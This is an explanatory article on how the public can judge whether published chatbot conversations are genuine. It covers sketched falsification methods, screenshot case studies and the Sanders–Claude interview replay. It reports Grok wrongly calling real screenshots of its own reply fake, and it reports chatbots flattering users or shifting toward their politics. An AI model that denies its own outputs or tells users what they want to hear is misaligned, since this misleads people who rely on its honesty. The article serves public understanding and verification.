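# How the public can check whether a published AI conversation is genuine

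## What a chatbot exchange contains and how a published copy can mislead

A published AI conversation is a copy of an exchange between a person and a chatbot, shown to people who did not take part in it. It may be a screenshot, a video, a link, or a few lines quoted in a speech. Politicians, campaigns and state media publish such copies as evidence of what a chatbot answered, and lawyers use them too. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *VCT* an American criminal case in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as a sign of intent, and lawsuits in which families submitted whole conversations as proof that a chatbot was defective.

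Readers usually have no way to tell whether such a copy is genuine, partly because anyone can edit a picture, but mostly because much of what shapes a chatbot's answer never appears on the screen.

### The parts of an exchange

The visible part of a chatbot exchange is a series of turns, each one a message from the person or an answer from the chatbot. The transcript is the text of those turns as someone published or stored it. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and whose servers produce the answers, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude.

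The model, the program that writes the answers, receives more text than the user sees. The provider places a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Every chat in Claude's apps starts with one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for its current models and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on.

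Users can add their own standing instructions. ChatGPT applies these custom instructions to all of a user's chats and limits them to 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the rest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* notes that people who open a shared link, a web page where OpenAI displays a copy of a chat, do not see the instructions.

A chatbot's memory can bring in material from outside the published chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that answers can draw on past chats, saved notes about the user, files and connected accounts such as Gmail. A "Sources" panel may appear below an answer to show what contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the panel may miss some factors, and shared links leave it out. Claude has memory on by default for personal plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a chat started on the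 web with memory off has a crossed-out icon next to its title, while a chat with memory on has no icon. A screenshot of an ordinary Claude chat therefore doesn't show that memory was in use. Claude does not store political topics by default, though users can change that. Both companies let users start a chat without memory, so anyone who wants to publish an exchange that doesn't draw on memory can do so.

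Many chatbots can also use tools to search the web, read files or run code. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, and a web page may change after the chatbot reads it.

Finally, users can edit an earlier question or regenerate an answer with a button. In the OpenAI forum thread *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a user believed that more than 300 messages had vanished after editing a question. The reply explained that ChatGPT starts a new branch from the edited question and keeps the later messages on the old one, which the user can bring back with a toggle. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a help page for the college's users, lists "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise" under the regenerate button, so a user can steer the answer without typing. Providers change these controls often. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll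 Responses*, another OpenAI forum thread, users complain that ChatGPT locks earlier messages once they send a new one.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a single step. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In the paper's toy example, four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step for the next token.

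Suppose those four candidates were possible first words of an answer about whether a bill raises taxes, with "Probably" (as in "Probably not") at 64 percent and "Yes" at 2 percent. Most people who asked would read that the bill probably does not raise taxes, but about one in fifty would get an answer starting with "Yes". Because every later word depends on the words before it, the rest of that answer would tend to support the yes.

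A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The figures above are for a temperature of 1. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the leading candidate's probability rises to 87 percent at 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at 2. At zero, the software always takes the top candidate, but even this does not guarantee identical answers. As *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes, the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on which other requests the server is handling in the same batch, and a different order can give slightly different results. When two candidates are nearly tied, that could change the word.

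How much answers vary in practice depends on the model and the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put multiple-choice questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. A typical model gave its most common answer between 63 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models fill in survey answers ten times at a low temperature. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one of the two survey items.

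Models may be less consistent on political questions that call for a written answer. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested older models on loaded questions about German politics, meaning questions that assume some claim about a party's position. It asked each question three times and checked whether the model reacted the same way each time, for instance by rejecting the assumption or going along with it. The type of reaction varied for 39 percent of the questions with a GPT model and for 77 percent with a Llama model. A third model, BLOOMZ, hardly varied because its answers were consistently vague. These figures can't show how typical one particular published answer is, which someone could find out only by asking the same question many more times.

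### Five questions about any published copy

"Is it genuine?" bundles together several questions, and a copy can pass on some of them while failing on others.

- Origin: did the named model, run by the named provider, produce the text?
- Integrity: are the published words the words that the person and the chatbot exchanged, unaltered?
- Completeness: did the publisher leave out any turns before, between or after the published ones?
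- Hidden context: what shaped the answer without appearing in the copy, such as a system prompt, custom instructions, memory, earlier chats or files?
- Typicality: how often does the model give such an answer to the same input?

### One exchange, falsified six ways

Take an invented bill that lowers income tax a little and raises the tax on fuel. A campaign worker who opposes it asks a chatbot, "Would the bill raise taxes on a typical family?" The chatbot answers, "Probably not. It would save about $200 in income tax and pay about $120 more for fuel." The worker then asks about a trucking company, and the chatbot answers, "Yes. It would pay considerably more." The worker wanted a yes for the family. (A supporter of some other bill could use the same methods to get a no.)

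The crudest method is to open the screenshot in an image editor and replace the first answer. This compromises both the copy's integrity and its claimed origin, since the model never produced the new words. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the technology site MakeUseOf estimated that such an edit took five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and showed a real and a faked ChatGPT screenshot side by side. It advised readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons, but conceded that no method is guaranteed to work.

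A neater method requires no image editing. A web browser works from its own local copy of a page, and the developer tools built into the major browsers let anyone retype the text in that copy. The worker changes the answer there and takes an ordinary screenshot. Integrity and origin still fail, but the fonts now match because the browser drew them. A video of the screen would show the same false text. The provider's server still holds the original answer, so reloading the page brings it back.

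The third method is to drop turns. The worker cuts the first answer and the second question, so the question about the typical family is followed directly by "Yes. It would pay considerably more." The chatbot did write those words, but about a trucking company. Each remaining turn is real, but leaving out the turns between them makes the answer appear to respond to a different question.

For the fourth, the worker writes a custom instruction: "Always lead with what a tax bill would cost people, and answer in one sentence." In a new chat, the same question now gets "Yes, a typical family would pay about $120 more in fuel tax." The worker publishes all the visible text of the chat, which doesn't include the custom instruction. This copy is misleading only on the question of hidden context.

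A subtler instruction can also change a chatbot's answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) put a short description of the user's political type in the system prompt and asked 13 models to comment on policy news. All 13 shifted toward the position they associated with that type. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), the most changeable models moved by as much as 9 points to the right or 7 to the left. The researchers also instructed the models not to mention the user's identity, and the answers still looked fairly balanced. The judges, which were also language models, flagged 30 percent of the answers for treating one side as the only defensible one, compared with 18 percent when the models had no information about the user. The judges' ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, so the exact sizes of these effects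 are somewhat uncertain.

The fifth method is to dictate the answer. The worker opens a chat with "When I ask about the bill, reply with exactly this sentence: Yes, this bill is a tax increase on working families." The worker then asks about the bill, gets that sentence, and publishes only the question and the reply. The copy fails on completeness because the opening message is missing. If the worker puts the order in the custom instructions instead, no turn is missing, but the copy fails on hidden context. Either way, the copy passes on origin, because the named model did produce the sentence, even though a campaign worker wrote it.

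In the last method, the worker asks the original question, presses the regenerate button until there are fifty answers, and publishes the only one that begins with "Yes". The worker adds no instruction or hidden text and alters nothing, but the published answer is not typical of the model. An answer with a 2 percent chance comes up on average once in fifty tries. Replay, which means sending the published question to the model again and comparing the answers, would most likely return "Probably not". That would suggest that the published answer is unusual, but it could not show that the screenshot is fake.

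In all three examples (the hidden instruction, the dictated sentence and the best of fifty), the published question and answer appeared together on the screen exactly as readers see them. The provider could check its records and truthfully confirm every word, so all three will pass a check limited to whether the words are authentic.

### Hashes, signatures, keys and certificates

Most of the stronger checks use a few tools from cryptography. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. A digital signature is a value that the signer makes from the hash with a secret key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

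A toy digital signature for the sentence "The bill cuts taxes" can be worked out by hand. To compute the hash, the signer replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet (A is 1, B is 2), adds the numbers to get 200, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2. The signer's secret key is 7. To sign, the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33 again. The remainder, 29, is the signature.

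The public key is 3. To check the sentence, a reader raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2. The reader then computes the hash of the published sentence, also gets 2, and accepts it. If someone has changed the sentence to "The bill raises taxes", the letters add up to 208 and the hash is 10, which doesn't match the 2 obtained from the signature.

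With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret key or find another sentence with the same hash. Real systems use keys hundreds of digits long and much stronger hash functions, so neither is feasible in practice.

A forger could still make a pair of keys and claim that the public one belongs to OpenAI. A certificate protects readers against this. It is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain organization, signed by a third party whose own key the reader's software already trusts.

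If the provider signed the worker's question and answer together, checking the signature would expose the altered image, the retyped page and the false pairing. It would expose the hidden instruction and the dictated sentence only if the signed data also included the custom instructions and the earlier turns. A signature on one answer cannot show that the worker threw away the other forty-nine.

### Authentic answers can still be wrong

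Even if a copy passes on all five questions, the chatbot's answer may be false, so checking that it is true takes separate evidence. Chatbots make things up fairly regularly, and BGR's *Many AI Experts Don't Trust AI Chatbots* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, finds people's high trust in ChatGPT "interesting" for that reason.

The chatbot may also simply be agreeing with the user. When users in Fu and colleagues' experiment stated an opinion openly, most models shifted toward it, and the share of answers that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 percent. (One model, Kimi K2.5, shifted the other way.) Wording alone can also sway the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed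 the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for models that anyone can download and 4.2 percent for closed ones. A careful reader can notice loaded terms in a transcript but cannot see how the model would have answered the other wording.

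## Disputed screenshots of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, 2023 to 2025

The campaign worker's screenshots are easy to judge because the example is invented and all its facts are known. In real cases, people have only the screenshot and whatever else they can find out. In three episodes between 2023 and 2025, a state broadcaster, a government minister and many social media users reacted to such screenshots. Outsiders could establish much more in some of these episodes than in others.

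### ChatGPT on Ukraine, March 2023

On March 28, 2023, the Twitter user @KanekoaTheGreat wrote "ChatGPT says the US overthrew Ukraine's government in 2014" and attached screenshots. They appeared to show ChatGPT's answer to a request for a short essay on how the United States "has been involved in coups and regime changes throughout history". According to the essay, the US government had backed a coup against Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. The user also posted text with a similar claim that seemed to come from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

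RT, a Russian state-owned broadcaster, reported on the tweets within hours. It said ChatGPT had put the 2014 uprising "on the list of coups that Washington has been involved in", and treated this as evidence that the United States had engineered Yanukovych's fall. A website called EnVolve claimed in a headline that ChatGPT "admits" it. By March 31 the thread had 2.6 million views. Maitland (2023) followed the story in *Russian State Media Uses AI Chatbot Screenshots to Advance False Claims* for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

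Outsiders could see who had posted and repeated the screenshots, but not whether ChatGPT had written the essay. Maitland calls the answers "purported" and reports no attempt to rerun the prompt in ChatGPT. NewsGuard tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that same month, but on other false claims. NewsGuard says in its *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) that OpenAI did not reply when asked to comment on those results. Repeating the Ukraine prompt would have helped only a little, because answers vary by chance.

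The prompt took American involvement in coups for granted and asked for an essay about it, so a model that wrote one was following instructions rather than admitting anything. Neither chatbot had special knowledge of what happened in Kyiv. Maitland writes that there is no evidence that the United States orchestrated the uprising. It began in November 2013 with protests against Yanukovych's decision to suspend preparations for an agreement with the European Union, and parliament voted 328 to 0 to remove him. Readers could therefore reject RT's conclusion without knowing whether the screenshots were real.

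### Gemini on Modi, February 2024

The next episode turned out differently because Google responded. In February 2024 the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering the question "Is Modi a fascist?" about India's prime minister. The South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India* quotes the reply that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Critics also complained of unequal treatment because Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

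On February 23, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, wrote on X that the answer violated the country's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) reports that he also flagged the post to Google and the ministry, a sign that further action might follow. The article doesn't mention any check of the screenshot beforehand.

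Google's statement appeared in the Indian press the next day. "We've worked quickly to address this issue," a spokesperson said, adding that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Google would have had every reason to call the screenshot a forgery if it thought it was one, so by replying this way it in effect confirmed that Gemini had produced an answer of this kind. It did not confirm the exact words, what came earlier in the chat, or how often Gemini answered that way. Google also changed the system, which made it much harder for anyone else to find out by asking again.

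One answer per leader was not enough evidence of unequal treatment. Someone would have had to ask about all three many times in the same words.

Details also changed as the story spread. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, describes a question about whether Modi's policies were fascist, which differs slightly from the question the South China Morning Post quotes. Suchit Ahuja, an assistant professor at Concordia University, complained that Modi was "being called a fascist in an AI response", although the word in Gemini's quoted answer was some experts' description of his policies.

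The government soon issued an advisory to technology companies. According to the Internet Governance Project on March 12, 2024, companies needed explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label their systems as fallible and embed metadata in AI-generated content to make it traceable. With an election months away, the government warned them against threatening "the integrity of the electoral process" and gave them 15 days to report what they had done. Critics said the advisory would stifle innovation, and the project pointed out that the IT rules do not explicitly cover AI models. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed mainly at large platforms and that startups would not need permission, though its text made no such distinction. The screenshot that started the dispute was probably genuine, but the minister accused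 Google of breaking the law before Google's reply gave outsiders good reason to believe the screenshot was real.

### Grok on two posts, June and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when users tag it, and many do so to ask whether something is real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted 353 such requests about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Grok answered 312 of them.

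On June 8, 2025, an X user shared a screenshot with the caption "Musk has now deleted this tweet". The screenshot showed Musk replying "Just like I took your wife" to a post by Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff. Miller's wife, Katie, had gone to work for Musk. Grok's answer to a question about the post was that it "likely existed and was deleted". The answer included a caveat that the screenshot might be fabricated, but cited the engagement figures and context as consistent with Musk's behavior. Musk then replied, "No, it's fake ffs. I never posted this", according to The Independent's *Musk is forced to correct his own AI*.

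That denial was weak evidence, since Musk would have had the same motive to deny a real post. *Elon Musk Did NOT Respond 'Just like I took your wife'* (Dean Miller, 2025), a Lead Stories fact check, gives better evidence. Stephen Miller's original post was still up, without the reply beneath it. Searches of Musk's account and of Microsoft Bing, whose index may keep traces of deleted posts, also found nothing. The earliest copy of the supposed reply came from an account whose owner describes making "memes and satire tweets". The owner had deleted it, but it survived in an archive.

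Four weeks later Grok made the opposite mistake, calling genuine screenshots fake. On July 6, a user asked whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok answered as if it were Musk, writing, "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly". The reply went viral, and in a follow-up Grok apologized for "the slip" and wrote that it was not Musk. Almost a day after the original reply appeared, it disappeared from X, and Grok began telling users that the screenshots of it were fake, writing to one of them, "I don't respond in first person as Elon."

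The screenshots of Grok's reply about Musk and Epstein were real. Kat Tenbarge, who wrote *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (Spitfire News, 2025), had made a screen recording of the reply while it was still up. Someone can change the text on a page before recording it, but this reply had been public for most of a day, and Grok's apology acknowledged it. The screenshots' authenticity does not establish whether Musk visited Epstein's home.

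### Why asking the chatbot is no check

Grok seems to have based its answers about both screenshots on how plausible they were. In June it relied on Musk's habits, and in July on its own usual behavior. But forgers try to make their fakes plausible, and the Epstein reply attracted attention because it was so odd. A model's input normally includes no record of what it wrote to other people. Grok can search X, but a deleted post and one that never existed look much the same in a search.

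A chatbot might still recognize its own style. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. The researchers then showed every text to every model and asked whether it had written the text and, separately, which of the ten models had.

The models picked the right author 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of those texts. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82.1 percent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90 percent, because each model had written only one text in ten. GPT-5 and Grok almost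 never answered "yes", so a "no" from either isn't evidence of forgery. In one explanation, GPT-5 wrote that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM, by contrast, claimed nearly half of all the texts as its own.

Some other researchers have had better results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sums up three earlier studies. One found some self-recognition, which extra training could make very strong, another found none that was consistent, and the third found that some models did clearly better than chance. Newer models may well improve on this. But even a model that knew its own style perfectly would have trouble detecting most of the tricks the campaign worker could use. Changing "Probably not" to "Yes" doesn't alter the style of an answer, and a sentence that the worker tells the model to repeat really does come from the model.

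Chatbots also make mistakes when they check other people's material. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that many of Grok's checks during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were accurate, but that it had called two altered photos of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi genuine. That October, Grok told users that MSNBC was passing off footage from 2017 as new. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025), published by That's Nonsense, explains that the footage was new. Senator Ted Cruz had accused the network of lying in a post he later deleted. Since February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has routinely asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about the claims it checks. Some answers described AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official.

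Worse, AI search tools often sound confident when they are wrong. In a March 2025 test reported by DW, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked eight of these tools to identify the source of article excerpts. The tools failed on 60 percent of the queries, and Grok failed on 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. These tests are old for this field, and tools that search more thoroughly should be better at tracing public material, but they still could not find the original if it was a private chat.

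Some people now use requests for a check to draw attention to fake screenshots, and such a request can make a forgery look like an honest question. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (September 2026) described an account labeled "parody & satire" in its bio. The account posted what looked like screenshots of New York Post headlines and asked Grok in the caption whether the stories were real.

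### How fact-checkers test a screenshot

The quickest check is to compare the screenshot with the real interface. Thompson (2026), in *Chelsea Clinton Did NOT Post "Close but no cigar Trump!!!"*, noticed that a supposed post by Clinton lacked the @ sign that X puts before usernames. This catches careless forgeries, but not those made by editing the text of a real page in the browser. Image generators are also getting good at imitating whole screens. According to Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*, the German newsroom CORRECTIV got ChatGPT to fabricate a screenshot of a news article in a browser window. Notebookcheck describes a run in which the model added the desktop around the window, with a comment that this made the picture more realistic. A chat window is probably easier to imitate than a newspaper's front page because it has only a few lines of plain text.

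Fact-checkers learn more by looking for copies that different people made independently. If thousands of people see a real post, their screenshots will show different times and different numbers of likes. Majumder (2025), in *Viral screenshot of Trump’s post on Modi not responding to tariff concerns*, found that the copies of a supposed Trump post all showed it at the same moment. So many people were unlikely to have taken a screenshot at once, so the copies probably came from a single image, which carried an influencer's watermark. Majumder also reasoned that the press would have covered such a post if it had been real.

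Readers can also ask the supposed author. One screenshot appeared to show the Indian news agency ANI mocking Modi's absence from a G7 photo. ANI's editor flatly denied it, according to *Did ANI share & delete X post on Modi being ignored* (Bhattacharya, 2025). One user who had shared the image said they had made it, but the fact-checkers could not confirm this from the file's metadata.

The equivalent for chatbots is to ask the provider, which may have the original on its servers. In May 2024, odd answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results, were circulating widely. Google (2024) responded that there were "a very large number of faked screenshots", and that the overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared. It admitted that others were real, including one that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" using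 a satirical article. These admissions make the denials more credible, but readers still had to trust a company with an interest in the outcome. Google also encouraged people to run the searches themselves, but by then it had made more than a dozen changes to the system, so failing to reproduce an answer could no longer show that a screenshot was fake.

### Why private chats are harder to check

Most of these methods work only if the original was public. Public events also leave records that can be checked. Full Fact's *Fake transcript of Farage-Kuenssberg clash shared online* (2026) reports that when a transcript of a shouting match between the politician Nigel Farage and the BBC presenter Laura Kuenssberg spread on Facebook, the BBC could confirm that no such interview had taken place. AAP's *Aussies targeted by fake reports of political squabbles* checked invented quotations attributed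 to Australian senators against the Senate's official transcript and found none of them there.

Ordinary chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are private. No search engine indexes them, no archive saves them and no stranger takes a second screenshot, so a fact-checker can't conclude anything from failing to find another copy. Only the user and the provider can compare a screenshot with the original, but the user may have forged it and the provider has to protect its users' privacy. The user can publish a shared link, but nobody can force them to. Grok's public replies on X are the exception, which is largely why outsiders could settle the Epstein case. If the same sentence had appeared in a private chat in the Grok app, outsiders would have had only Tenbarge's recording and the company's account to go on.

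Thompson, Lead Stories and Full Fact exposed forgeries from 2026 that imitated an X post, newspaper headlines and a television interview, but none that imitated a chatbot window. Forged political chats may be rare, or they may circulate unchecked because fact-checkers have so little to compare them with.

### Who gains when nobody can tell

Doubt caused by forgeries also helps people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

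Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a made-up statement in which the politician called the story false, on the grounds either that nobody can know what is true these days or that opponents were out to get them. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

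When the scandal came as text, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. When the scandal came as video, three of four tests found no clear gain in support. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

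It is less clear why the denials worked. Belief that the politician had "really said" the words fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent in the last experiment, which asked about this most directly. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no significant drop. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial could have been due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it has always been.

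A fact check seemed to help in the experiment that tested one. The appeal to uncertainty produced a gain of 0.08 standard deviations, and a correction reduced it to almost nothing. But the gain was small to begin with, and participants saw the correction immediately, which rarely happens in real life. None of the experiments used chatbot screenshots. A screenshot of a chat is a picture of text, so my guess is that denials of one work more like denials of text than denials of video.

 

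Denials can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a damaging recording as AI-generated, but investigations later showed it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed the comments under Ardol's post and found that only 1.9 percent trusted it and believed that AI was involved. People who comment on a politician's post are not a cross-section of the public. Many commenters pointed to the inside jokes and local slang in the recording, which they thought no AI could produce. That reasoning would not apply to a chatbot's answer, because anyone can get text in ChatGPT's style from ChatGPT.

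Proving that some screenshots are genuine could make the rest easier to deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend in terms of probability. Suppose 100 embarrassing screenshots are in circulation, 80 genuine and 20 forged, and nobody can tell which are which. If someone denies one of them, a reader should give the denial a 20 percent chance of being true. Now suppose 60 of the genuine ones carry a digital signature that forgers cannot make. Nobody can plausibly deny those 60, but 20 of the 40 unsigned screenshots are forgeries, so a denial of an unsigned one has a 50 percent chance of being true. People with genuine screenshots from a chatbot that offers no signatures would then be harder to believe.

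## Senator Sanders's interview with Claude and the attempt to repeat it

On March 19, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, posted a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude about privacy. As with any private chat, outsiders had no original to compare the video with. But they could hear every question in it, so anyone could put the same questions to Claude and compare the answers, as a blogger soon did.

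### The video

*AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table* (Carvão, 2026) describes Sanders sitting at one end of a long conference table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. According to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* (Aiello, 2026), the phone speaks Claude's answers in what sounds like a young woman's voice. The video had about 2.6 million views when Aiello wrote about it five days later.

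Most of the eight exchanges are about personal data. Claude tells Sanders that companies make money by combining people's browsing history, location and purchases into detailed profiles, and that political campaigns use the same data to persuade voters. Sanders then asks whether there should be a moratorium on new data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. Claude answers that a moratorium would allow more time, but that targeted rules, such as requiring companies to get consent before collecting data, might work better.

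Sanders replies that AI companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent such rules. He says Claude may be right that rules would be better, but they aren't going to happen soon, and he asks whether a moratorium would make sense given that. Claude answers, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and calls a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

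Sanders was open about the video's purpose. Its description, reprinted in Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), says that Claude's words about the dangers of AI are "shocking and should wake us up". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions the video as part of a wider campaign that also included a video about human extinction and a trip to California to confront technology executives. Daly's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (2026) reports that, six days after the interview appeared, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the building of data centers, a policy Claude had endorsed in the interview.

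### What the critics objected to

Mike Masnick made the most detailed case against the video in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*. He argues that the questions led Claude toward alarming answers. Sanders began by asking what would surprise Americans about how AI collects their information, which presumes that something would. Masnick also argues that chatbots tend to agree with their users, especially under pressure, so Claude's change of mind is weak evidence about data centers. He adds that nobody outside Sanders's team knows whether someone primed Claude beforehand or changed its system prompt.

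Masnick interviewed Claude about the video after telling it that the interview was meant to show how silly the exercise was. Claude then criticized Sanders's questions. Masnick published the transcript, disclosed that he had primed Claude, and told readers to trust his interview no more than Sanders's.

Masnick's account of the moratorium exchange is not quite accurate. Masnick writes that Sanders told Claude it was wrong, and later writes that Sanders said it was being naive. But in the passage Masnick quotes, Sanders allows that Claude may be right, and only Claude uses the word "naive". Masnick repeated the inaccurate version to Claude in the second interview and Claude went along with it, which lends some support to the point that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

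It is less obvious that Claude gave in to pressure in the first interview. Sanders's second question added the premise that targeted rules had no chance of passing. Someone who prefers such rules could reasonably support a moratorium if the rules cannot pass. The premise also had some basis. International Business Times UK reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political group opposing strict AI regulation, and that Meta set aside tens of millions for another. But companies that can block targeted rules can presumably block a moratorium too. Claude did not raise this objection and instead said that a moratorium would give lawmakers leverage.

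Other critics thought that Sanders's name had shaped the answers. Gizmodo reproduces a post by Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, who wrote that Claude admitted to large-scale data collection when the user was Sanders but called it mostly harmless when the user was Donald Trump. That would fit the experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which models shifted toward the politics they associated with the user. But Manidis's evidence was a picture of chats posted on X, so it needs the same checks as the video.

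In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier's only comment was that Claude "is actually pretty good on the issues". The first reader to reply thought it "obvious" that Sanders's team had told Claude how to speak, but the only evidence they gave was that Claude had praised Sanders at the end.

### What the video leaves out

Neither Sanders's office nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly how the team set up the conversation. Of the five questions to ask about any published copy, viewers can reasonably answer only the one about origin from the video, because it shows a phone running what looks and sounds like Claude. The video doesn't show which Claude model was answering. Reddit users quoted by Aiello thought it was Sonnet, which is faster and cheaper than Opus, the most powerful type at the time.

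Viewers also can't tell whether the phone had custom instructions, whether memory was on, what came earlier in the chat, how many takes the team filmed or what it cut. Some of these could have influenced Claude unintentionally, for instance if staff had rehearsed the questions in the same chat. An uncut recording that began with the settings screen and a new chat would have removed much of the doubt.

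Claude's endorsement of a moratorium does not by itself show that the interview was faked, even though Anthropic tries to keep Claude out of partisan disputes. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten the system prompt to tell Claude not to volunteer political opinions, and Anthropic lists a reluctance to take strong partisan stances on complex issues among the traits it wants Claude to have. But Sanders had asked for an opinion, and models do not always behave as their makers intend. Readers can check whether Claude would endorse a moratorium by asking it.

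### The replay

Mike Bailey and Cora 7, an AI assistant that ran on Claude, tried to repeat the interview within days and described the results in *Hello Mr. Thompson. I think he’s talking to you*. They had noticed the sentence about being naive. Cora 7 wrote that Claude tends to update its analysis when it gets new information but does not usually disparage its previous answer.

They first sent Sanders's questions, word for word and in the same order, to Claude through its API, which lets programs use the model without the app. They added no system prompt and let Claude write its own answer to each question. Its arguments were much like those in the video, and it also changed its position on the moratorium, this time saying that the political reality "changes the calculus significantly". Unlike the Claude in the video, it also said that it could not verify the user's identity.

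In the first test, Claude's answers differed from those in the video, so the conversation leading up to the crucial question was different too. Bailey and Cora 7 therefore ran a second test, in which they gave Claude the video's exact transcript, both questions and answers, up to Sanders's reply about lobbying, and had it write only the next answer. They did this three times each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

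All six answers shifted to supporting a moratorium, and none contained the word "naive". The post concludes that the change of position is real but "the dramatic framing isn't". The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

The replay has several weaknesses. It appeared on a personal blog, in a post drafted by an AI that runs on Claude, so Claude was in effect the source of the evidence about its own way of talking. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were no longer the newest Claude models, and the video doesn't identify which model Sanders used. Sanders also spoke to the phone app, which gives Claude a system prompt and reads its answers aloud. Anthropic says that its updates to the apps' system prompt do not apply to the API. Claude may well write in a chattier style, with phrases like "I was being naive", when its answers will be read aloud.

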